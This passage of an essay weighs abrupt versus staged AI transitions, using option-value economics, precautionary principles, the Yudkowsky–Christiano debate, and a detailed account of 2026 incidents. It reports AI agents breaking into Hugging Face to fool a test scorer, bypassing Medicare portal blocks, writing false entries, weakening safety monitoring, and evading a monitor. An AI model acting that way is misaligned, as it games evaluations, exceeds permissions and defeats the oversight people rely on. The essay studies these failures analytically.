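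Unpredictability can make a permanent loss more likely. Suppose people's influence is five steps above the level from which they can't recover, and each year a coin toss decides whether it moves one step up or down. The chance that it falls to that level within 25 years is about 33%. If conflict doubles the size of the steps, the average yearly change is still zero, but the chance rises to about 56%. If resistance instead leaves the steps at their original size and gives each year a 60% chance of an upward step, the chance of ever falling to that level stays below 14%, however long this continues.

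So resistance makes a change reversible only if it pushes fairly consistently in one direction. For that, people need something to return to, such as working skills or a country that took a different path, and control over something the other side can't do without. The writers had both in 2023, since they still knew how to write scripts and the studios could not make their programmes without them. If AI takes over most of that work, a strike of the same size may not even delay a programme.

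## When a recoverable change is better than an abrupt one

A hospital that keeps training doctors while an AI does their work is paying for the option to return to human doctors, which it may never need. Whether the option is worth the money depends on how likely the AI is to perform worse than expected, how much the hospital will learn about the AI before the last doctors retire, and how much the training costs. Economists worked out how to weigh these factors in the 1970s, while studying decisions about forests and roads.

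### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, similarly concluded that an efficient policy will generally place some restrictions on activities that permanently damage the environment. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

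Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open while information is still arriving. Suppose a road is worth 50, and the forest in its way is equally likely to turn out to be worth 90 or nothing to the next generation. The forest's average value is 45, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. But suppose the planner could learn the forest's value by waiting a few years, and building late would reduce the road's value by 10. If the forest proves worthless, the planner builds the road for a gain of 40. Otherwise, the planner keeps a forest worth 90. Waiting is therefore worth 65 on average, 15 more than building at once.

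The effect requires uncertain future benefits, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn more before the next decision (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*). If people could regrow an old forest overnight, the planner would have no reason to wait. The original proofs also covered only all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in a straight line with the size of the investment.

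*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a short proof that, for all-or-nothing choices, if waiting is best with poor information, it is still best with good information. Better information makes waiting more valuable because only people who have not yet committed themselves can act on it. The paper also shows that information matters only if it could change what people do. For example, a study of a forest has no option value if the planner would build a road through it whatever the study found.

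Epstein assumes that information arrives by itself as time passes. That is reasonable for the value of a forest but doubtful for a new technology, because people may learn little about its faults until somebody uses it. In that case, people can give up a lot by waiting and still learn almost nothing. Introducing the technology in stages partly solves this problem, since it produces information while most people can still go back.

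### An abrupt change and a staged one

Suppose an abrupt and permanent change has a 60% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of bringing a loss of 100. On average it is worth 20. Making the same change in stages reduces its value by 10 either way, but if things go badly, people can undo it and lose only the 10. On average the staged version is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

That assumes undoing the change always works. If it works only with probability r, the staged version is worth:

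0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 100 − 10 = 10 + 40r

A staged change is better than an abrupt one if the chance of failure, times the chance that undoing the change works, times the size of the loss, is more than the cost of staging. Suppose failure would mean a loss of 100 and staging costs 20. If the chance of failure is 80%, staging is better whenever undoing has more than a 25% chance of working, so even an unreliable way back can be worthwhile. If the chance of failure is 5%, even a perfect way back would save only 5 on average, and the abrupt change is better.

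When the possible loss is large, however, a staged change can be better than an abrupt one and still be worse than no change. If failure meant a loss of 1,000, the abrupt change would be worth −340 on average and the staged version −350 + 400r. Staging would be better than the abrupt change if undoing worked more than 2.5% of the time, but it would be better than leaving things alone only if undoing worked more than 87.5% of the time. An AI company could therefore show that its careful release is safer than a rival's reckless one without showing that the release is worth the risk.

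### When better information calls for less caution

Epstein found that the effect can fail when people choose how much to commit. It holds in one of his examples, in which a planner can turn any share of a region's farmland into highways but can't turn highways back into farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it is best to pave now. The effect can fail for a person who divides their wealth between spending now and spending in two later periods. Epstein proved that expecting better information about investment returns leads such a person to spend less now only if their relative risk aversion is below 1. (This number measures how strongly a person dislikes gambles with a given share of their wealth.) Above 1, they spend more now, even though they can't get back the money they spend.

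For example, suppose that an investment in the second period will either quadruple a saver's money or lose three-quarters of it, with equal chances, and that savings from the first period earn no interest. A saver with a relative risk aversion of 2, who values all three periods equally, sets aside 71.1% of their wealth if they must invest before learning the outcome. If they will learn the outcome first, they set aside 70.3%, because they can avoid the worst mistakes later and so need a smaller reserve. A saver with a relative risk aversion of ½ instead sets aside more if they will learn the outcome first, 73.8% rather than 71.9%.

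The same reasoning could apply to a whole society. People who confidently expect to learn how to repair some kind of damage may sensibly accept more of it today, though they will regret this if they never do.

Narain and her colleagues think such failures are rare. They simulated savers whose dislike of risk and wish for steady consumption could vary separately. The effect failed only when savers strongly wanted to consume similar amounts in each period, and dislike of risk did not cause the failure. They consider this a special case because economists usually add up an investment's benefits over time. That is a fair assumption for a road but less convincing for all of human affairs, since a very good decade doesn't make up for one in which people starved.

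They also reinterpret Epstein's example of a firm that has to buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Better information sometimes makes the firm buy more machines, which Epstein took as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that if workers can't easily replace machines, a firm with more machines can choose from a wider range of output, so the larger purchase is the flexible one. They preserve the effect partly by redefining flexibility, but they are right that people sometimes have to do more to keep their options open, as the hospital does when it keeps training doctors.

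*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a simpler test. The effect holds if information is worth more to people who have more flexibility. This is usually true of decisions about whether to release a technology, because someone who learns of a fault can do more about it if they can still withdraw the product.

### One large risk or twenty small ones

The many-transitions picture can seem safer simply because each step is smaller. But a single event with a 10% chance of permanent disaster is barely worse than twenty transitions with a 0.5% chance each. The chance of surviving all twenty is 0.995²⁰, or 90.5%, which leaves a total risk of about 9.5%. Other assumptions give very different totals:

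| Risk of permanent disaster in each of twenty transitions | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% each time | 88% |
| 0.5% each time | 9.5% |
| 0.5% at first, falling by a fifth after each transition | 2.4% |
| 0.5% at first, rising by a fifth after each transition | 62% |

If each of the twenty transitions were as dangerous as the single event, dividing the change up would make disaster almost nine times as likely. The risk per transition has to fall a long way just to offset their number. Containment could lower it. For example, if each transition still had a 10% chance of going badly wrong, but people could confine nineteen out of twenty failures to one place or industry, only 0.5% of transitions would end in permanent disaster. Containment is much less likely to work when every place shares the same flaw, as with the hundred hospitals using one AI model.

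If people learn enough from each transition to cut the risk of the next by a fifth, the total risk for twenty transitions falls further, to about 2.4%, and it would stay below 2.5% even if the transitions went on forever. Without learning, a 0.5% risk at each transition makes a disaster more likely than not within 139 transitions. If the technology becomes dangerous faster than people learn to handle it, as in the last row, a series that starts with very small risks ends up far worse than the single event.

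Several transitions are safer than a single one if failures stay local and people learn from them, but neither is guaranteed. The number of transitions gives no protection by itself.

### Rules for people who don't know the odds

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the possible outcomes of most new technologies are, so several writers have proposed principles for acting without such estimates. These principles differ mainly in how people should act until they know more.

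Karl Popper drew his principle from politics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) largely to explain the origin and nature of totalitarianism. In it he contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which reforms one institution at a time. He objected that a blueprint for all of society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few" (quoted in *The Politics of Democracy*). Such rulers tend to silence complaints, so they don't find out what is going wrong. If they change everything at once, they also can't tell which change had which effect. A piecemeal reform that fails does limited damage, and people have a fair chance of tracing the cause.

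Popper's argument explains why learning might be easier with many small changes, but it assumes that people can still correct a mistake when they find it. David Collingridge doubted this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His dilemma of control, quoted in full in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, is that people can easily control a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow". One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that by then some people and organisations have an interest in keeping the technology and obstruct its control.

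The dilemma matters for the worked example because undoing a change requires both knowledge and control. Suppose people review a technology once, when a fraction t of its spread is complete. Assume for simplicity that the chance they have recognised any serious problem is t, and the chance they can still reverse it is 1 − t. Then r = t(1 − t), which peaks at 25% when the spread is half complete. At 25%, the staged change is only as good as the abrupt one, so under these assumptions no review date would make staging the better choice.

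Collingridge's answer was to make technology easier to correct. Genus and Stirling list his suggestions, which include keeping several technical options available, designing systems that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few large, specialised ones. If such measures kept the chance of reversal at 80% halfway through, r would rise to 40% and the staged version would be worth 26. Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite the dilemma ignore these remedies.

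The precautionary principle puts more weight on preventing harm in the first place. SEHN's *In Defense of the Precautionary Principle* traces it to environmental law in the 1970s. A weak version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, applies to "serious or irreversible damage" and says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Declaration, covers any threat to health or the environment and requires the people who propose an activity to bear the burden of proof. Taken literally, the stronger version would rule out almost everything, because nobody can prove that a new product will never hurt anyone.

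*The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) reserves the principle for a limited set of cases, chiefly those where the harm could become global. It argues for severe limits on genetically modified crops but does not apply the same rule to nuclear power, on the grounds that the harm from a nuclear accident is more limited and better understood. Its view of the crops depends on disputed claims about how far a modified gene could spread and what it would do. But the distinction between local and global harm makes sense for repeated risks, because people can withstand many local failures, whereas even a small risk of global ruin becomes a large one if they take it often enough.

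Max More, who expected a surge rather than a singularity, wrote *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology and asks them to count the benefits people would lose. He also wants people to treat natural and technological risks alike and to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. His main complaint about the precautionary principle is that its supporters imagine the worst a technology could do but assume that doing without it does no harm. He points out that applying the principle consistently would have prevented electricity, X-rays and the chlorination of water.

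These examples support More's case only in part. X-rays did spread without proof of safety, and they burned or killed some of the early doctors and technicians who used them. Others learned from those injuries, and shielding and lower doses became normal. The harm was terrible for the victims but confined to people near the machines. A technology whose first serious failure affects everyone would not allow the same kind of learning.

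More's principle and the Rio Declaration's differ less than their names suggest. Both give special weight to irreversible harm, and More also wants people to set a date for reconsidering each decision. But he also tells them to put immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones. A possible catastrophe from superintelligence is irreversible, uncertain and, in many people's view, distant, so his criteria conflict, and he doesn't explain which should take priority.

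In 2006 the futurist Jamais Cascio proposed the reversibility principle as a compromise for handling beneficial technologies with uncertain but potentially significant harms. The principle, quoted at length in the blog post *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), asks for "a strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse the decision". People should consider unintended uses, the benefits they would lose by holding back, and how a technology might interact with existing systems, and they should revisit the question as new information comes in. For instance, Cascio wanted companies to design genetically modified crops so that people could remove them from the environment if problems emerged.

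Cascio's principle is the closest of these to the irreversibility effect, and it gives clear advice in some cases where the others don't. The Kurzweil Library's *Dangerous Knowledge* (2006) connects it with the decision to publish the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus online. A strong precautionary rule forbids publication because it might do harm, while More's principle permits it unless critics can make their case. Cascio's principle emphasizes that scientists who withhold the genome can still publish it later, but can't take it back once they do. The benefits of publishing might still be large enough to justify it.

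Cascio himself wondered whether reversal is always possible and whether anyone can foresee the outcomes well enough to plan for it. He regarded the principle as a rule of thumb that would sometimes be wrong. The blog post adds that companies won't withdraw a harmful technology that makes money, that bans create black markets, and that armies never give up a weapon. The last claim is too strong, since the United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 and South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990. But the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, so one country's reversal doesn't guarantee that others will follow.

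### What a slower change costs

The most common objection to this caution is that delay harms people. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was killing about two million people a year. A year's delay might have led to more than a million additional deaths. Commenting on More's principle, Econlib (2007) argues in economic terms that prevented progress is as much a loss as the visible losses from change, even though people never see it. Kelly agreed on his blog, The Technium, that in a fast-changing world, leaving things as they are can do great harm that only becomes visible over time.

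These losses are also irreversible for the people who suffer them. A patient who dies a year before a treatment arrives can't benefit from its careful testing. Delay, like action, therefore usually has some effects that can't be undone.

Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that people should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delaying it exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. Suppose that staging in the worked example costs 5 per year instead of a fixed 10. If the change can always be undone, staging is better than the abrupt change as long as it takes less than eight years. If undoing works only half the time, the limit is four years. A delay with no end date, or one during which nobody is studying the problem, fails Bernanke's test fairly quickly.

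Delay matters less when the danger threatens everyone's future, because waiting a few years loses only a small part of the possible benefits to later generations. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will give this argument less weight. An elderly patient hoping for an AI-designed cure, for example, might rationally accept a larger risk than a child's parents would.

Half-measures can also be more dangerous than either the old state or the new one. On 3 September 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight, because a gradual switch would have caused head-on collisions. The change was abrupt but reversible. Piecemeal reform can also achieve little, as when replacing a few of the British coal wagons saved almost nothing.

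In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes the risk of taking a step, which comes once, from the risk of remaining in a state, which grows with the time people spend in it. Suppose an abrupt transition has a 10% chance of disaster, while a gradual one is safe in itself but takes twenty years, each with a 1% risk of disaster, perhaps because rival countries are racing to build military AI. The gradual route then has a total risk of about 18%, and would be safer only if it took less than about ten and a half years. People who plan a staged change should therefore try to end each stage in a condition they could live with for a long time, in case the next stage never comes.

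Another difficulty with making AI policies easy to reverse is that their opponents will sometimes reverse them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful AI models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

To include this risk in the worked example, let f be the chance that someone reverses a change that was going well, losing its gain of 100. The staged version is then worth 10 + 40r − 60f. If undoing a bad change works 80% of the time and a good change has a 20% chance of being reversed, the staged version is worth 30, which is still more than the abrupt change. With r still at 80%, the abrupt change is better if f rises above about 37%. Being able to reverse a change is therefore most valuable when the people who control the reversal can tell whether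 the change is going well and care whether it is.

A policy that is easy to reverse can also be less effective while it lasts. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains that companies can't usually recover the money they invest, so uncertainty gives them a reason to wait. This makes stable and credible policy important for governments that want to encourage investment. A company that expects the next government to repeal a safety rule has little reason to spend years building the equipment and hiring the staff to comply with it.

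Finally, some good changes should be permanent. Smallpox has caused no natural infections since 1977, and hardly anyone wants it to be easier to bring back. Scientists still disagree about whether to destroy the virus samples held in laboratories in the United States and Russia or keep the option of using them for research. Destroying them would not rule out the disease's return, because the genome is public and biologists can now build viruses from their genetic code.

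The end of smallpox was irreversible, as people wanted, and it left them as able as before to correct their other mistakes. So it is better to ask whether a change is recoverable than whether it is reversible. A permanent rule can even protect people's ability to change course. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment abolishing democracy or the protection of human dignity. German voters can't remove that rule by the ordinary procedure, but it helps them keep the power to reverse most other decisions.

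## Whether small failures teach enough to prevent large ones

People can correct a mistake only if they find out about it. Earlier arithmetic showed that a series of transitions is much safer when people learn from each one, and they would learn mostly from warning shots, which are harmful but survivable incidents that reveal a danger before a larger one occurs. A warning shot prevents nothing, however, unless three conditions hold:

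- Someone notices the failure.
- They work out what caused it.
- They fix the cause before the next, more dangerous step.

If each condition held 80% of the time, assuming the earlier ones did, people would learn from only about half of their failures.

The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what can happen when people respond quickly to a failure without understanding it. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people. Investigators then put a Comet's body in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Later designers could use this finding, but some AI researchers think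 a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from what went wrong.

### The argument that there is no second try

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, set out this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Scientists usually succeed after many failures, but Yudkowsky argues that this method stops working at the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He doesn't think the problem is impossible, and says he wouldn't call it impossible if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

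He compares today's methods to the sigmoid, a mathematical function that most neural networks used for decades before researchers found a simpler one that worked much better. A textbook from the future might contain equally simple solutions for giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Without that textbook, people will have to make the critical try with methods that work much less well.

People can still practise on weaker AIs, but Yudkowsky argues that this would not be enough, mainly because some problems may not appear until an AI is dangerous. An AI that can't overpower its makers has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, because they could retrain it or switch it off. That reason disappears once it can overpower them. Tests on the weaker AI may not reveal whether its goals are good. If an AI with bad goals passes a test exactly as often as one with good goals, even a thousand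 passes don't make good goals any more likely. Yudkowsky also expects AI to gain abilities quickly, which could make many safety methods fail at the same time.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach once it has left. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software produced figures in imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Navigators noticed a problem during the flight, but nobody found the cause in time. NASA could send another probe, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not try again after losing control of a superintelligence.

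The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* objects that the book switches between claiming that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's and claiming that this would happen with any techniques. The narrower claim is easier to accept, but it leaves room for people to develop better techniques by studying the failures of weaker systems.

### What weaker systems can teach

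Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed with much of the argument, including that AI might well permanently take power from humanity, that there might be no "fire alarm" that convinces everyone of the danger, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone were convinced. He also agreed that people have to get the first critical try right.

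He argued that researchers can still learn something useful beforehand. They can produce small versions of the failures they fear, try different remedies, and see which ones work. In his view, the lack of a second try makes the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists. A company whose bridges keep falling down has to fix the fault before it can sell another, but a company can build a more powerful AI without knowing how to control it.

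Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, raised a related objection to the book in *More Was Possible* (2025). She argued that the claim about a single try depends on AI becoming far more powerful very suddenly, an assumption the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, people will deal with a series of systems, each a little more dangerous than the last, and can study how each one fails.

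*Contra Collier on IABIED* defends the book against Collier's objection that its argument needs a sudden jump. The usual reply is that however gradual the progress, some system will be the first that could take over. That is true, but Christiano had already accepted it. The disagreement is about how much people can learn from the system just before that one. They can presumably learn more if it is 5% weaker than if it is a hundred times weaker.

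A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress could be gradual and predictable until AI can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence. In that case, people would have to stop at exactly the point where AI was good enough to help them with safety but not yet much more capable than they were. How likely such a jump is depends on how hard it is for AI to improve AI, which is still unsettled.

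Even without a jump, progress has to be slow enough for people to respond. Suppose an AI with a capability of 1 is the first to do serious harm, an AI with a capability of F is the first that could cause a disaster nobody recovers from, and capability doubles every D months. The time between them is:

D × log₂F months

If F is 100 and capability doubles every five months, people have about 33 months. If they need nine months to notice, understand and fix each failure, they can do so three times. If capability doubles every month, the growth is just as smooth, but people have less than seven months, which isn't enough to fix even one failure. Nobody knows what F is, but the failures of 2026 are evidence of how long people take to respond.

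### How long people took to notice

The best-documented failure of the year was the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

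OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a system that many of them shared. Security staff blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the system, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

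The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not know for another week that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' role.

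An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, before the larger attack on Hugging Face in July. On 18 June, the agent was looking up public spending on medicines when the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it access to some information. The agent got around the blocks and reached files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered this during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. The June failure was therefore discovered too late to serve as a warning of the larger one.

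OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the company wrote to a public mailbox that officials checked once a day, and that the department took another five days to tell the country's cybersecurity centre. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

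The government's own systems had also missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. The damage was minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

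On 16 September, OpenAI published its first six reports of its agents misbehaving. They did not include the Medicare breach, apparently because OpenAI takes longer to publish cases that affect outsiders. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

Other organisations have had similar failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

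Noticing failures is therefore the condition that the evidence from 2026 supports least. People did discover these failures, but often only after the next one had happened, and nobody can count those still undiscovered.

### How well people understood the causes

Investigators did much better at working out what had happened. On 26 August, less than seven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and the AI-safety group Redwood Research published a 91-page one. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

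The transcripts showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The first explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers, but METR found that they had worked out within hours how to produce them. They believed the scorer would also check whether they had solved each problem in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

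OpenAI's investigation helps explain why the agents didn't give up. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. During one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and the training had reinforced this behavior.

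Different causes call for different remedies. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have stopped agents that could already produce them, but teaching a model to report that a problem is impossible, and then stop, might have. The two investigations did not fully agree on the cause, however. OpenAI still described looking up solutions online as a primary cause, while METR thought most of the agents were trying to understand the scorer.

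METR's investigation was also small. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, notes in his summary of the same title that the agreed scope did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were effective (Greenblatt, 2026).

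One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these restrictions and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. In July, METR had asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

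The investigators were lucky that the agents wrote down their thinking and made little effort to hide it from people. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained deliberately false entries by agents, but these were small, easily noticed experiments in fooling the scorer. An AI trying to deceive its developers might leave far less evidence, so the investigation doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that behaves well until it can win.

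Some later cases have been harder to explain. On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. It said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported.

So the evidence from 2026 is fairly good support for the condition that people can understand a failure, at least when the AI leaves a readable record and its developer lets outsiders see it.

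### What changed afterwards

OpenAI quickly locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for success) on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before July, it used AI to monitor the written reasoning of agents in many training runs, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. It now requires this monitoring in all training and testing where a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff are now expected to pause the activity after any alert of the highest severity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that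 it is false. This rule might have helped in May, when the people who saw the first signs did not get the tests stopped.

Nobody outside the company has shown that these measures are enough. METR reported in October that two researchers had spent three weeks testing the monitoring system OpenAI was using on 21 July and had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. Because they tested the system in use at the time of the incident, their results are more useful for judging how much needed fixing than for judging the changes OpenAI has made since.

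The evidence about the next model is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its permissions. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings could both be right, because they come from different tests. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky assumes that lessons from one system help with the next, but so far it is unclear how much they helped even between two OpenAI models.

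Governments have moved more slowly. Australia set up a taskforce whose findings will contribute to a law on AI standards. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, companies will have a stronger financial reason to follow up early signs like those in May, which would help with the institutional problem Christiano described. But the case could also make companies less open. METR wrote that while drafting its report it was conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigations, and a company that expects to be sued over what it publishes has another reason to publish less.

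### Whether correction can keep pace with capability

AISI's hacking tests give some idea of how quickly the danger is growing. The institute builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can break into them without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network, which has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

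AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Building and preparing the network took five months, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives typical times and costs:

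| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was in some ways easier for the models than a real attack would be. The network was smaller and simpler than most real ones, and no human defenders were watching it. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

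These reservations apply more to estimates of how dangerous the models are than to estimates of how fast they are improving. The security company Irregular found a similar improvement in its own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category.

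AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need. It had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models exceeded even that trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by half in 84 days, the time between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, and 34-fold in the two years that a government might need to pass and enforce a new law.

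Defenders can use AI too, and they have a head start because the strongest models are usually closed, meaning their developers control who can use them. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI sees this head start as time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and no reliable safeguards. AISI found that it had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven. If the same lag applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, defenders have until some time between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its measurement can't predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

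Haigh advised organisations to deal with security flaws within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems they can't monitor or repair. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new. Organisations that have failed to follow it for years may not manage to in a few months.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the condition that people fix the cause before the next step. OpenAI took about three months to go from the first signs in late May to new rules in late August. At that pace, people could respond to eleven failures in a row during the 33 months of the earlier example. If each response needed a new law that took two years, they could respond to only one. Even OpenAI's response came too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened about six weeks after the first signs.

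## Which safety measures suit each picture

When people can't respond to failures fast enough, they can either slow the technology down or make its failures easier to survive. Those who expect a single event mostly want to slow the technology down, while those who expect many transitions mostly want to prepare for failures. Some measures that reduce the danger in one picture increase it in the other.

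### Halting or slowing development

Yudkowsky and Soares make MIRI's case for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international authority to monitor all large collections of AI chips, and suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without its supervision. They would also ban published research on more efficient training, since better methods would let people build the same AI with fewer chips. If a country refused to stop, they think others should be prepared to destroy its data centres. They suggest such a low limit because nobody knows how capable an AI must be to take over, and if the limit were slightly too high, there would be no chance to correct it.

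Halting development postpones the singularity if it is a single event. In the many-transitions picture, a halt postpones thousands of separate changes, most of them harmless or useful, and prevents people from learning about the faults of the systems they would have built.

A halt also has to come when researchers can use the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His argument is less convincing if, as Yudkowsky argues, the worst problems won't appear in weaker models.

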